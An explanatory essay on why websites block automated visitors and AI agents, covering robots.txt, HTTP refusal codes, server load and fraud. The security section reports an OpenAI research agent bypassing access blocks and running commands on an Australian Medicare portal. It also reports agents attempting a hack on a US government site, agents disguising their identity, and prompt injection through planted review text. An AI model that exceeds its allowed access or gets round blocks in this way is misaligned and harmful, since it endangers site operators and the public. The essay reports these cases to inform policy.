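# Why Websites Refuse Automated Visitors, and Which Reasons an AI Agent Should Respect

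## Automated visitors, the rules that turn them away and the interests behind them

A no-agents rule is any rule or block that a website uses to refuse some or all automated visitors, meaning software that loads pages without a person controlling it. These rules now matter to ordinary users because people send AI agents to websites to look things up, compare prices and place orders. About one in five popular sites turns away an AI agent that identifies itself as one. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the site, seldom explains why.

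Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to find the cheapest refundable hotel room within walking distance of a conference in Lisbon. The agent checks four booking sites. Three return rooms and prices. The fourth returns only the code 403, "Forbidden", although the traveller could see its rooms in an ordinary browser. The agent can report that it compared three sites and that the fourth refused it, or it can look for another way in, for instance by posing as an ordinary browser. Which it ought to do depends a good deal on why the site refused, and the agent can learn almost nothing about the reason from a bare 403.

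### Kinds of automated visitor

The traveller's agent is one of several kinds of software an operator may have had in mind. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of how AI agents behave on websites, sorts AI bots into training crawlers, search crawlers, assistant crawlers and browsing agents. An assistant crawler is better called an on-demand fetcher, because it retrieves a page when somebody asks a question and does not crawl in the usual sense. A browsing agent, or browser agent, clicks, types and buys in a web browser much as a person would. Fetchers and browser agents are both user-directed agents, since each visits a site to carry out one person's request.

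| Visitor | Examples | Pages it takes | Purpose | Can it act on the site? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training crawler | GPTBot, ClaudeBot | Often much of the site | Material for training AI models | No, it reads |
| Search crawler | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | Often much of the site | An index for later searches | No, it reads |
| On-demand fetcher | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | Typically one or a few | An answer for one person | Rarely, it mostly reads |
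| Browser agent | Google-Agent, Claude for Chrome | As many as the task needs | A task for one person | Yes |

Automated visitors differ widely in how many requests they make. Google tells site owners that it aims to crawl as many pages as it can on each visit without overwhelming the server, while a fetcher typically makes a single request. A browser agent falls somewhere between. To find the price of a hotel room, it has to enter the dates, load the results and open a few of the hotels, roughly as the traveller would have done by hand.

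Cloudflare, a company that many operators pay to handle traffic between their sites and the public, distinguishes crawlers from agents in *The age of agents* by whom they serve. A crawler does one repetitive job for the company that runs it, whereas an agent told to book a flight works for the person who wants to fly. The distinction is imperfect because the company that supplies the agent also gains from the visit, and a booking site's operator may care more about that company than about the traveller.

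A badly behaved crawler can copy too much or send requests too often, and a browser agent can also spend money and write things that other people will read. Wang and colleagues built a test website where seven browser agents were told to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes. Many such agents also work inside the user's own accounts, and *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) lists stored passwords, email, calendars and financial accounts among the things they can reach.

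### Channels of refusal

Operators refuse visitors through several channels, often more than one at a time. The best known is robots.txt, a public text file in which a site asks named or all automated visitors to stay out of some or all pages. A complete rule can be two lines long:

```
User-agent: ExampleAgent
Disallow: /
```

The upper line names the visitor and the lower line names the pages, in this case the whole site. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard for these files by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, allows comments, which software skips, but defines no field for a reason. Under the standard, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Cloudflare's documentation calls the file "advisory, not enforceable", since any visitor can send any name. A name that a visitor gives for itself is a declared identity, while a verified identity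 comes with proof, such as a cryptographic signature. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13% of 668,523 websites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers by name.

It is debatable whether robots.txt applies to the traveller's agent. Koster and colleagues define crawlers broadly, as automated clients, which includes the agent. But their example is a search engine that follows links from page to page, and the inconvenience they mention is a visitor that goes through the entire site. AI companies have answered the question differently. OpenAI tells site owners that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that the company removed wording to the contrary on 9 December 2025. Google gives the same reason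 for letting its user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, generally ignore the file. Anthropic has Claude-User obey it, and covers the browsers it hosts for Claude on a separate page. The same two lines therefore keep out Claude-User but may not stop ChatGPT-User or Google-Agent.

Terms of service are the conditions an operator publishes for using a site, and they may forbid automated access outright. They leave far more room than robots.txt to explain the reasons for a rule. But few visitors read them before loading a page, and they do not stop it from loading. An operator who relies on them has to act afterwards, for example by closing an account or going to court.

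The server itself can also refuse a request. It sends a three-digit status code with every response, and five of these codes relate to refusals.

| Code | Plain meaning | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 401 Unauthorized | The visitor has not logged in, or the login failed | Valid credentials |
| 402 Payment Required | The visitor must pay, though the code has no settled use | Payment, if the site offers a way to pay |
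| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request and will not fulfil it | Perhaps other credentials, perhaps nothing |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The visitor has asked too often in a given time | Waiting, then asking less often |
| 503 Service Unavailable | Overload or maintenance has put the server out of action for now | Waiting |

Both 429 and 503 indicate a cause for the refusal, and the server can send either with a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait. A visitor can receive a 429 without having made too many requests itself. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, let the server decide how to identify visitors and count their requests, so an agent could reach the limit on its first request if the server counts it together with others from the same network. They add that a server under attack may do better to drop connections without sending a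 status code.

The 402 code would be the most informative of the five if sites used it consistently. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines 401, 403 and 503, still reserves 402 for future use. A March 2026 draft from the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, would give 402 a working payment procedure. The draft, *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), is a proposal with no standing yet.

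The remaining code, 403, is the one the traveller's agent received. MDN's *HTTP response status codes*, a reference work for web developers, describes it as the refusal of a client whose identity the server knows. This is too narrow, because Fielding allows for refusals unrelated to credentials, and an agent that never logged in can receive one. A server may even return 404, "Not Found", to hide that a forbidden page exists. Fielding recommends, but does not require, that servers explain errors of this class in the page that comes with the code and say whether the condition is temporary. Fielding also recommends that the visitor's software show the explanation to the user, which an agent fails to do if it receives an explanation and reports only that "the site was unavailable".

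A human-verification challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, withholds the page until the visitor passes a test designed for people. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rebuilding the web around agents, observes that such tests make human biological capability a condition of entry. The traveller's agent does not meet that condition, although the person it works for does. Anthropic states that its crawlers and fetcher will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs.

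Finally, an intermediary such as Cloudflare or its competitor Akamai can block visitors for the operator, because it receives requests before the site's own servers do. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* has separate settings for Search, Agent and Training, and customers can set each one to block everywhere, block only on pages with advertisements, or allow. The Agent setting covers both chat fetchers and browser agents, so an operator can't use it alone to allow software that reads but block software that buys. Not every block reflects a decision by the operator, since Cloudflare announced default blocks for new domains from September 2026.

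Robots.txt and terms of service are requests, because a visitor that ignores them still gets the page. Server refusals, challenges and intermediary blocks are enforced by withholding the page, but only from visitors that the software recognises as automated. The traveller's agent might well get in by identifying itself as something else, so it may still have to decide whether to respect an enforced rule.

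### One rule, five possible interests

Five interests account for most of the reasons an operator might have.

- **Server load and cost:** automated requests use computing power and bandwidth, and enough of them will slow a site or bring it down.
- **Security and fraud:** software can try stolen passwords and card numbers much faster than any person could.
- **Other users:** an automated visitor can harm the people who share the site with it, for instance by holding rooms that they want to book.
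- **Advertising:** a site that sells its visitors' attention earns nothing from a page that only software sees.
- **Competition:** the operator may want to keep a rival away from its data or its customers.

The booking site's robots.txt might contain the two lines above, with the name of the traveller's agent in place of ExampleAgent, for any of several reasons. An engineer may have added them because every room search sets off live price queries to hundreds of hotels. The fraud team may have asked for them after a run of bookings on stolen cards, or the customer service team may have done so because agents kept reserving rooms and letting the reservations lapse. The site may sell the top places in its results to hotels, and an agent that sorts by price ignores those placements. Or the agent's maker may be about to open a booking service of its own. The file would be identical in every case,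 and more than one of these reasons could apply at once.

Newer signals give crawlers slightly more information. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic began to recognise one that lets an operator refuse the use of its pages for AI training in general, without listing crawlers by name. A crawler can learn from it which use the operator objects to, but not why. The signal doesn't apply to a visit made to find somebody a hotel room.

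### Deference, and what an agent would need to know

Deference means following a rule because the operator set it, even when the agent's own judgement favours going on. Suppose the traveller's agent estimates that one more room search would cost the site a fraction of a cent and might save the traveller forty euros. The agent defers if it stops anyway, mentions the gap in its report and leaves the traveller to check the fourth site by hand. An agent that stays away because it expects its visit to crash the server is not deferring, since it would stay away even without a rule. Nor is an agent that has been stopped by a block.

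Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's access, and that sites should replace blanket blocks with rate limits and a requirement that agents identify themselves. This is attractive in the hotel case, where the site is open to the traveller but closed to the traveller's agent. However, their own account of human visitors complicates the argument. They write that open access assumed a visitor was one individual, moving at human speed, reading for personal use and accountable for their actions. The traveller's agent also serves a personal use, but it may move faster than a human, and whether anyone can hold a person accountable for its actions depends on how it identifies itself. An agent seems to be a fair stand-in for its user on some of an operator's concerns and a poor one on others, so the case for inherited access depends on the operator's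 reasons for refusing agents.

Three questions need separate answers here: what the operator wants, why the operator wants it, and whether that reason applies to this visitor.

A refusal doesn't always reflect what the website's operator wants. OpenAI publishes guidance for advertisers who want its crawlers to visit but whose websites turn them away. The guidance covers robots.txt first, then the bot protection that may be causing the problem. According to Google's *Changelog*, the company published a similar guide on 17 November 2026 for sites that want to let Google-Agent in. A refusal can also happen without anyone choosing it, because the robots.txt standard says a crawler that gets a server error when it requests the file must treat the whole site as closed.

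The two-line file does not include the operator's reason for the rule, and a rule and its reason seldom cover exactly the same visitors. If the booking site wrote its rule to spare its servers from crawlers that copy the entire catalogue, the reason hardly applies to a single search for two nights in March. If it wrote the same rule to protect its income from sponsored listings, the reason applies well to the traveller's agent, because the traveller will never see the page. A reason can also cover visitors that the rule omits. An operator who bars GPTBot to protect advertising income may have just as much cause to object to a new browser agent that the site's robots.txt does not yet mention.

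An agent that defers to a website's operator needs to know only what the operator wants. If it instead decides for itself whether to follow a rule, it must also learn the reason for the rule and judge honestly whether that reason applies to its own visit.

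## Server load and cost

Server load is the one of the five interests that an agent could come closest to measuring itself. Every page costs the operator something to send, and the agent knows roughly how many pages it is about to request and what kind. The kind can matter as much as the number, because one request may cost the operator many times more than another to the same site.

### What one request costs

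When the traveller opens a page, the request usually goes first to a nearby data centre that belongs to the operator or an intermediary. If the data centre has a recent copy of the page, called a cached copy, it returns that copy. Otherwise, it forwards the request to the origin server, where the site runs. The origin server looks up the data, builds the page and sends it back, and the data centre keeps a copy for the next visitor. *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, an April 2026 Cloudflare article by Wildani and Ahmad, compares a missing copy to a library book that has to come by inter-library loan.

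The operator's cost depends on how often a copy is missing:

```
cost = requests × (share cached × cheap cost + share uncached × dear cost)
```

Suppose that serving a page from a cache costs 1 unit and serving it from the origin server costs 20 (these prices are invented). If the cache can serve nine out of ten requests from readers, their average request costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units. A visitor whose requests all go to the origin server costs 20 units per request, about seven times as much.

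The traveller's agent comes close to being that visitor. Search Engine Journal's *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?*, which summarises a report by the hosting company Kinsta, lists carts, internal search and filtered product lists among the pages that use the most resources. A cart page typically bypasses the cache, and the server may have to run code and query a database to produce it. Hua and Xiao (2026) note in *Semantics Delivery Network* that prices also go out of date quickly, which limits how long a copy stays useful. The agent may be the only visitor all day to request a list of refundable rooms near one conference for two nights in March.

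The formula treats both prices as fixed, which is accurate only while the servers have spare capacity. An operator pays for enough machines to handle the busiest hour, so an extra request at four in the morning costs almost nothing, while the same request at peak time delays every request behind it. The formula also leaves out staff costs. *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025), a talk by a Wikimedia engineer, lists engineering time as a cost alongside traffic, computing and power.

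### Wikimedia's bill for bots

The best-known measurements come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, which is requests that go past the regional caches to the core data centres. Bots make so many of these requests because crawlers read in bulk, often opening pages that hardly anyone else does, while people tend to read about the same topics at the same time.

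Bots accounted for 65% of the expensive traffic and 35% of the views, a ratio of 1.86. People accounted for at most 35% of the expensive traffic and 65% of the views, a ratio of at most 0.54. Dividing the first ratio by the second suggests that a bot's view was roughly 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a person's. If 10% of human views reached the core data centres, about 34% of bot views would, and at the invented prices above, the average bot view would cost 7.5 units, compared with 2.9 for a person's.

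That calculation assumes that both percentages count the same things, and they may not. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller's slides repeating the figures for the IETF later in 2025, describes the 65% as bots "using all available access points", whereas the 35% covers only page views. Bots also visit Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review system, and use its programming interfaces. If bots made half of all requests, the ratio would drop from 3.4 to 1.9. The ratio could also be higher than 3.4, because the 65% is a minimum. Wikimedia's staff noticed the bots because most of the expensive traffic did not run JavaScript as a browser would, and a bot that does run it could pass for a reader. A bot's page view costs more than a reader's on any of these readings, but 3.4 is only a rough guide to how much more.

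When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections filled up and pages loaded slowly. Mueller and colleagues write that the surge should not have caused trouble, and they point to the growth in background traffic. The bandwidth used for multimedia files had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because automated programs were copying images for AI models.

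More recent figures measure the volume of automated traffic but not its cost. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported that 57.4% of web traffic came from "agentic bots". According to Beri, in *Bots surpass humans in global web traffic for the first time*, the figure is the share of HTML page loads on Cloudflare's network that came from all bots, not just agentic ones. Two months earlier, Wildani and Ahmad had put automated traffic at 32% of all traffic on the same network, including search engines, advertising networks and tools that check whether a site is up.

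Crawlers can also increase the server load from human visits. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, ran AI traffic through a prototype they modelled on Wikimedia's caches. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this test, the share of requests that found no cached copy doubled when AI made up 25% of the traffic and tripled at 100%. If AI requests missed the cache three times as often as human ones and had no other effect, the 25% mixture would have had only 1.5 times the misses (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3). The additional misses probably occur because a cache has limited room, so pages that one crawler requested once push out pages that many people want, and people's requests start to miss too.

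How much this happens depends on the cache. On one machine in Cloudflare's network, Wildani and Ahmad found that the cache served a clearly smaller share of requests, though they call the effect of crawlers "still relatively limited". Their early experiments suggest that a different rule for discarding old pages could prevent any effect on human readers. Smaller organisations have had more trouble. The same article lists Fedora, a Linux project that blocked entire countries after crawlers slowed its servers, and Read the Docs, a host for software manuals where crawlers downloaded large files hundreds of times a day.

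### What happens when somebody asks a question

Nearly all of this evidence is about crawlers, and the traveller's agent is not a crawler. Chen and colleagues studied on-demand fetchers. They set up two websites, one behind Cloudflare and one with no intermediary. Between September and November 2026, they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, about the pages. Each page contained codes that a model could not guess, and each address carried a tag, so the researchers could match every answer to the requests behind it. The table shows how many requests one question produced.

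| What the site returned | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working page (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 500, a server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 503, with a ten-second Retry-After | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 429, with a ten-second Retry-After | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 403 or 404 | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| An endless chain of redirects | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

(The paper's appendix has narrower ranges for two of these rows: 3–4 for OpenAI after a 500, and 4–7 for xAI after a 403 or 404.)

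OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each made one request per question about a single working page. That may well be lighter than a human visit, since a browser normally also loads a page's images and scripts, and neither these fetchers nor xAI's requested the script file that a test page pointed to. xAI's fetcher sent several requests in parallel whether or not anything had gone wrong. It also downloaded all of a long page but read only the first half megabyte. At six requests per question, the operator of a 2 MB page would therefore serve about 12 MB for each question.

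No service acted on the Retry-After header. Anthropic's fetcher gave up after one failure, which puts less load on a struggling server than waiting ten seconds and trying again, but leaves the user without an answer. OpenAI's fetcher gave up after a 429 but retried the 503 before the ten seconds had passed. The header exists to prevent such early retries, since the server may already be overloaded.

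An agent may fetch many pages to answer one question, even if it requests each page only once. Chen and colleagues gave each model the address of the page it needed, so it did not have to search. They cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. When Wildani and Ahmad modelled agents that search, read and search again, 70% to 100% of the pages in each round were new. Like a crawler, an agent that works this way tends to request obscure pages, though on a much smaller scale.

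Sharing fetched pages between users reduces the load. In every completed trial through their APIs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page already fetched for another, with no new request to the site. If two hundred people ask ChatGPT about the same article within half an hour, the publisher may see one visit. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app shared pages between users every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for each question.

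Sharing stored copies can make answers stale. OpenAI kept a copy for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could give outdated answers for a day or more, and they mostly ignored the site's instructions on how long a copy stays good. On public counters that change every few minutes, Anthropic's answers ran about eleven hours behind. Such delays hardly matter for an encyclopedia article, but the traveller would be comparing one room at last night's price with three at today's, with no way of knowing it. A fetcher can check whether its copy is current by sending a conditional request, which lets the server reply that the page has not changed rather than send it again. None of the three fetchers did this.

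### Small loads that add up

One person's errand costs a site far less than a crawl. If the hotel search takes ten requests and all ten reach the origin server, it costs 200 units at the invented prices. A crawler that makes 100,000 requests a day at 7.5 units each costs 750,000 units a day, as much as 3,750 hotel searches.

An operator can fairly reply that 3,750 searches is not many. A popular agent might make that many on one site in a morning, and each would seem harmless to the agent making it. The argument that such searches add up is older than AI agents, and the federal district court for Northern California accepted it in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000). Bidder's Edge let people search many auction sites at once, and it crawled eBay about 100,000 times a day to keep its listings current. eBay objected, and after the two companies failed to agree on a licence, it blocked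 169 network addresses. Bidder's Edge kept crawling by rotating through other people's addresses.

Bidder's Edge put a small load on eBay by either side's figures. eBay put it at up to 1.53% of its requests and 1.10% of its data during certain periods, and Bidder's Edge at no more than 1.11% and 0.70%. These percentages don't quite fit the ruling's other numbers. If 100,000 requests were between 1.11% and 1.53% of the total, eBay received 6.5 to 9 million requests a day, yet according to the same ruling its users made 10 million searches a day. Since both sides were quoting peaks, "about one per cent" is a safe summary. eBay also claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 in damages over ten months, or 0.15 to 0.21 cents for each of some 30 million requests. The district court thought the method flawed, because eBay had charged Bidder's Edge for a share of its whole system instead of for any extra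 expense. It matters that outsiders can check such figures, because load is an easy reason to give for shutting out a rival. Meta gave that reason when it said that chatbots were straining WhatsApp.

eBay won a preliminary injunction all the same. Judge Whyte conceded that robots making up fewer than two in a hundred of a shop's customers, whom the other customers never noticed, would arguably threaten no irreparable harm. What persuaded him was that if Bidder's Edge could carry on, other auction aggregators would follow, and together they could slow eBay's site or bring it down. He had a further reason, which was that eBay owned its servers and Bidder's Edge was using part of them without permission, however small the part.

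Three years later, the Supreme Court of California took a narrower view of that further reason in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees, the last of them after Intel told him to stop. The court decided for Hamidi, by four votes to three according to the case digest Internet Library. It held that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass under California law unless they damage a computer system or impair its functioning, and Intel had no evidence of any slowdown or added cost. The majority noted that *eBay* and a similar ruling had relied in part on the effect that crawling could have, "especially if replicated by other searchers". A website could therefore still object to the combined load of many crawlers, but use without permission was no longer enough by itself.

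The argument depends on whether others will do the same. That was a prediction about auction aggregators in 2000, but it is close to certain for AI agents, because every copy of an agent runs the same software and will tend to make the same choice. It is therefore sensible to weigh the combined cost of all such visits. Some of that cost is not new, since many of these users would otherwise have visited the site themselves. But a person who would have checked two hotel sites by hand may well send an agent to ten.

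The timing of requests matters as much as their number. Suppose a small site can build ten pages a second and its human visitors need seven. One agent's ten requests, spread over a few minutes, fit easily within the spare capacity. But if a thousand people's agents each make ten requests within the same minute, perhaps because tickets have just gone on sale, the site faces about 167 requests a second. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025), a report on the online collections of cultural institutions, found that bots tend to arrive in bursts and that most collections notice them only once something has gone wrong.

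The *eBay* case also involved an early version of the distinction between crawlers and user-directed agents. eBay was willing to let Bidder's Edge search its site whenever a Bidder's Edge user entered a query, which would have meant less load and more accurate listings. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in advance so that its own searches would run faster. In terms of load, eBay's preferred arrangement closely resembled an on-demand fetcher.

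### Keeping the load down

An agent can do most of what is needed to limit server load and cost without knowing the operator's motives. It can send one request at a time, with pauses, and enter the exact dates and filters at the start to avoid opening the page of every hotel in Lisbon. It can save the results for the traveller's next question and reload only the price of the chosen room before booking.

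Limits like those in Wikimedia's robot policy barely affect a modest visitor. Since April 2025, Wikimedia has asked automated visitors to download media files over at most two connections at once and at no more than 25 megabits per second. An agent looking up a picture for one person would not notice, but downloading a single petabyte at that speed would take about ten years, and Mouzeli puts Wikimedia's media in the petabytes.

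The usual advice for anyone who wants all of a site's content is to download a dump, a file that contains it in bulk. Willison (2025), a software developer, sees "no excuse" for crawling Wikipedia when dumps exist. HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, objected in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues that Wikimedia had published no dump of its media files, which were the files in demand, for over a decade. Mueller answered that bots also scrape text that the dumps do contain, because their makers prefer one tool that works on every site. For a user-directed agent, a dump is usually the wrong choice, since downloading an encyclopedia to answer one question wastes far more bandwidth than it saves. An API, which lets software request only the data it needs, is a better choice where the operator offers one.

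An agent should also make itself easy to rate-limit. Chen and colleagues counted 7,774 network addresses behind 8,286 requests from xAI's fetcher, all of which were labeled as coming from an ordinary browser. An operator cannot set a limit for such a visitor and can only use measures that affect everyone, as was the case for eBay when Bidder's Edge began rotating its addresses.

When a server returns 429 or 503, the agent should wait for as long as the Retry-After header specifies or give up. The agent's own estimate of the harm is unreliable because it can't see the rest of the server's traffic, which the operator can. A line in robots.txt is weaker evidence about load, since an engineer may have written it years ago in response to a temporary problem.

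Even one visit can be too many, because a single request can set off heavy work, such as exporting a whole database or querying hundreds of hotels for live prices. An agent can also get stuck, as xAI's fetcher did when it followed up to 77 redirects after one question. The site may also already be failing. In *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe*, a forum thread about a reference site for robotics programmers, a user whose pages used to load in 2 to 10 seconds reported waiting 83 seconds, and someone replied that crawlers triggering resource-intensive operations were to blame. An agent that meets a delay like that can leave and try again the next day, whether or not the site has a rule against agents.

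## Security and fraud prevention

An operator worried about server load can tolerate a slow, considerate visitor, but one worried about fraud often can't, because a single log-in to somebody else's account does harm at any speed. The operator also has little evidence for telling an honest agent from a criminal's software, since both can send the same requests.

### Attacks that software makes cheap

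Much online fraud depends on repetition. Thieves have long lists of email addresses and passwords leaked from one site, and because people reuse passwords, some of the pairs will open accounts on another. If, for illustration, one pair in 500 worked, a person trying two pairs a minute would get into an account about every four hours, while software trying 20 a second would get into one about every 25 seconds.

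Thieves with stolen payment cards don't know which ones the banks have already cancelled. They can use software to test each card by making a small purchase on a shop's website. The shop then has to deal with the fees, refunds and complaints.

Thieves who get into an account can change its password and email address to lock out the owner, then spend whatever it holds. They sometimes trick the owner into giving them the password instead of guessing it. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, counted 89 notifiable data breaches in 2024–25 at Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, up from 50 a year earlier. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that 82 had a malicious or criminal cause, compared with seven in 2022–23. In most of these, customers had given their sign-in details to people posing as the agency. The figures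 exclude failed attempts.

Attackers also use software that requests page after page, submits unusual input, and checks the responses for weaknesses in the server. If a flaw is serious, one such request may be enough to expose the site's files.

### Why an honest agent looks like an attacker

A browser agent on the traveller's laptop uses an ordinary browser and a home internet connection, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, the site can't distinguish it from a person by its declared name or network address. The agent's typing is more likely to reveal it. Three of the seven agents they tested entered text with keystrokes 1 to 10 milliseconds apart, and three others pasted it all at once. Some made the pointer jump to a button without crossing the screen. A program working through a list of stolen passwords may well do the same.

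Some of the agents also appeared to be disguising themselves. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut. Skyvern, an open-source agent, reported New York time on a Mac where the other agents reported Los Angeles time. Neither was trying to defraud anyone, but fraud teams look for false locations.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish AI agents from people, using 1,000 trials by each agent and 546 by human volunteers. It scored 0.82 out of 1 with only the browser's characteristics, such as fonts and screen size, and 0.999 with typing, scrolling and mouse movements instead. It detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

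The classifier's advantage may not last, because agents can change how they type. Claude for Chrome normally fills in a field without any keystrokes, but it switched to keystrokes when the researchers prompted it to. The classifier also can't tell whether the software it detects is honest or hostile. All seven agents were doing harmless tasks, and an operator who used the classifier to block software would have turned all of them away. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, argue that many operators refuse all automated visitors because they can't tell helpful ones from harmful ones.

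### How a good filter lets in mostly attackers

Even a filter that could recognise hostile software would still admit many attackers if most automated log-ins were hostile. Suppose a booking site receives 10,000 automated log-ins in a day, 200 from honest agents and 9,800 from attackers. If its filter admits 95% of the honest log-ins and 2% of the hostile ones, it lets in 190 honest log-ins and 196 hostile ones.

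| Log-ins | Arriving | Admitted | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Hostile | 9,800 | 196 | 9,604 |
| All | 10,000 | 386 | 9,614 |

The filter admits 95% of honest log-ins and blocks 98% of hostile ones, but slightly more than half of the log-ins it admits are hostile because hostile log-ins outnumber honest ones by 49 to 1. For 95% of the admitted log-ins to be honest, the filter would have to admit only about 0.1% of the hostile ones, rather than 2%.

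Whether the site should use this filter or refuse all automated log-ins depends on how many of the hostile log-ins it lets through would succeed, and how much damage they would do. If the attackers are guessing from old lists and one pair in 500 works, the 196 hostile log-ins will open an account about two days in five. The filter is then worth using if the loss from one stolen account is less than the value of about 485 honest log-ins. But if the attackers got their passwords by deceiving customers, as they mostly did at Services Australia, nearly all of the 196 could succeed. Most businesses would then readily refuse all automated log-ins, because they would lose 200 honest ones but prevent almost as many thefts.

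The choice becomes harder as honest agents become more common. If 2,000 of the 10,000 log-ins were honest, the same filter would admit 1,900 honest and 160 hostile ones, so 92% of those admitted would be honest. An operator who had good reason to refuse all software a few years ago may have a weaker reason now, even if the number of attacks has hardly changed.

### Honest agents that do harm

An agent that logs in honestly can still do harm afterwards. A browser agent's model receives the text of each page along with its user's request, and it can't reliably tell which sentences come from the user. Anyone who can write on the page, for instance in a hotel review, can plant instructions for the agent to follow, which researchers call prompt injection. Wang and colleagues mention that a malicious site could extract users' private information this way.

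Planted instructions also endanger the site where the agent is logged in. If the traveller's agent reads such a review during a booking, it might change the email address on the account or reserve ten rooms. No log-in filter could prevent this, because the agent would be using a genuine customer's account and the right password.

An agent can also exceed its task without anyone planting instructions. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by Services Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the break-in the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament,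 the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* states that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, in an email quoted by Information Age, that the agent could run commands on the server by submitting them through the portal's public side, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had confirmed some of the files were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords.

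Services Australia did not learn of the breach for almost three months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went unread for about a day and a half. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the breaches also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI has since cut such research environments off from the live internet and gives them stored copies of pages instead. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

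This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is poor evidence of how often a consumer product would break into a website. It is better evidence that an agent can be harmful even when its task is harmless. The agent was supposed to look up spending figures, and when one way of getting them was blocked, it tried another.

Less serious incidents may be more common. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes an investigation by Transluce, an AI research lab, which found that agents apparently from OpenAI had unsuccessfully attempted a rudimentary hack of a US Department of Education site. Other agents, some of which Transluce could not clearly trace to OpenAI, were "using sites in unintended ways and sometimes violating explicit usage policies".

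Services Australia does not let people probe its systems, even with good intentions. Its *Report a cyber security system risk* asks anyone who reports a weakness to "not test or try to access our systems to check for security risks". OpenAI's agent went well beyond checking when it created a test file on the server. The agency's staff could not have told from the server's logs that the file was only a test.

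Many sites run the same software, so a single flaw can affect a large part of the web at once. If the flaw becomes public before operators have fixed it, some may limit access to their sites until they do. An agent that meets such a limit cannot show that its request is safe, so the sensible response is to come back later.

### Signed requests, step by step

Operators would have to guess less if agents could prove where they came from. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a way to do this with cryptographic signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes the method. In July 2026 the IETF still listed it as an individual draft, which is a proposal and not a standard, but some bot-detection companies have already begun to use the method.

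1. The company behind the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check one with the public key.
2. The agent signs a few facts about its request and sends the signature with it, usually along with the address of the public key.
3. The site, or an intermediary acting for it, fetches the public key from that address unless it already has a recent copy. It then checks that the signature matches and has not expired.
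4. The site decides what to do. It can admit, slow down or block all requests from that signer, much as it can with a network address.

The address is only a declared identity until a matching signature verifies it in the third step. The strength of the proof depends on what the agent signed.

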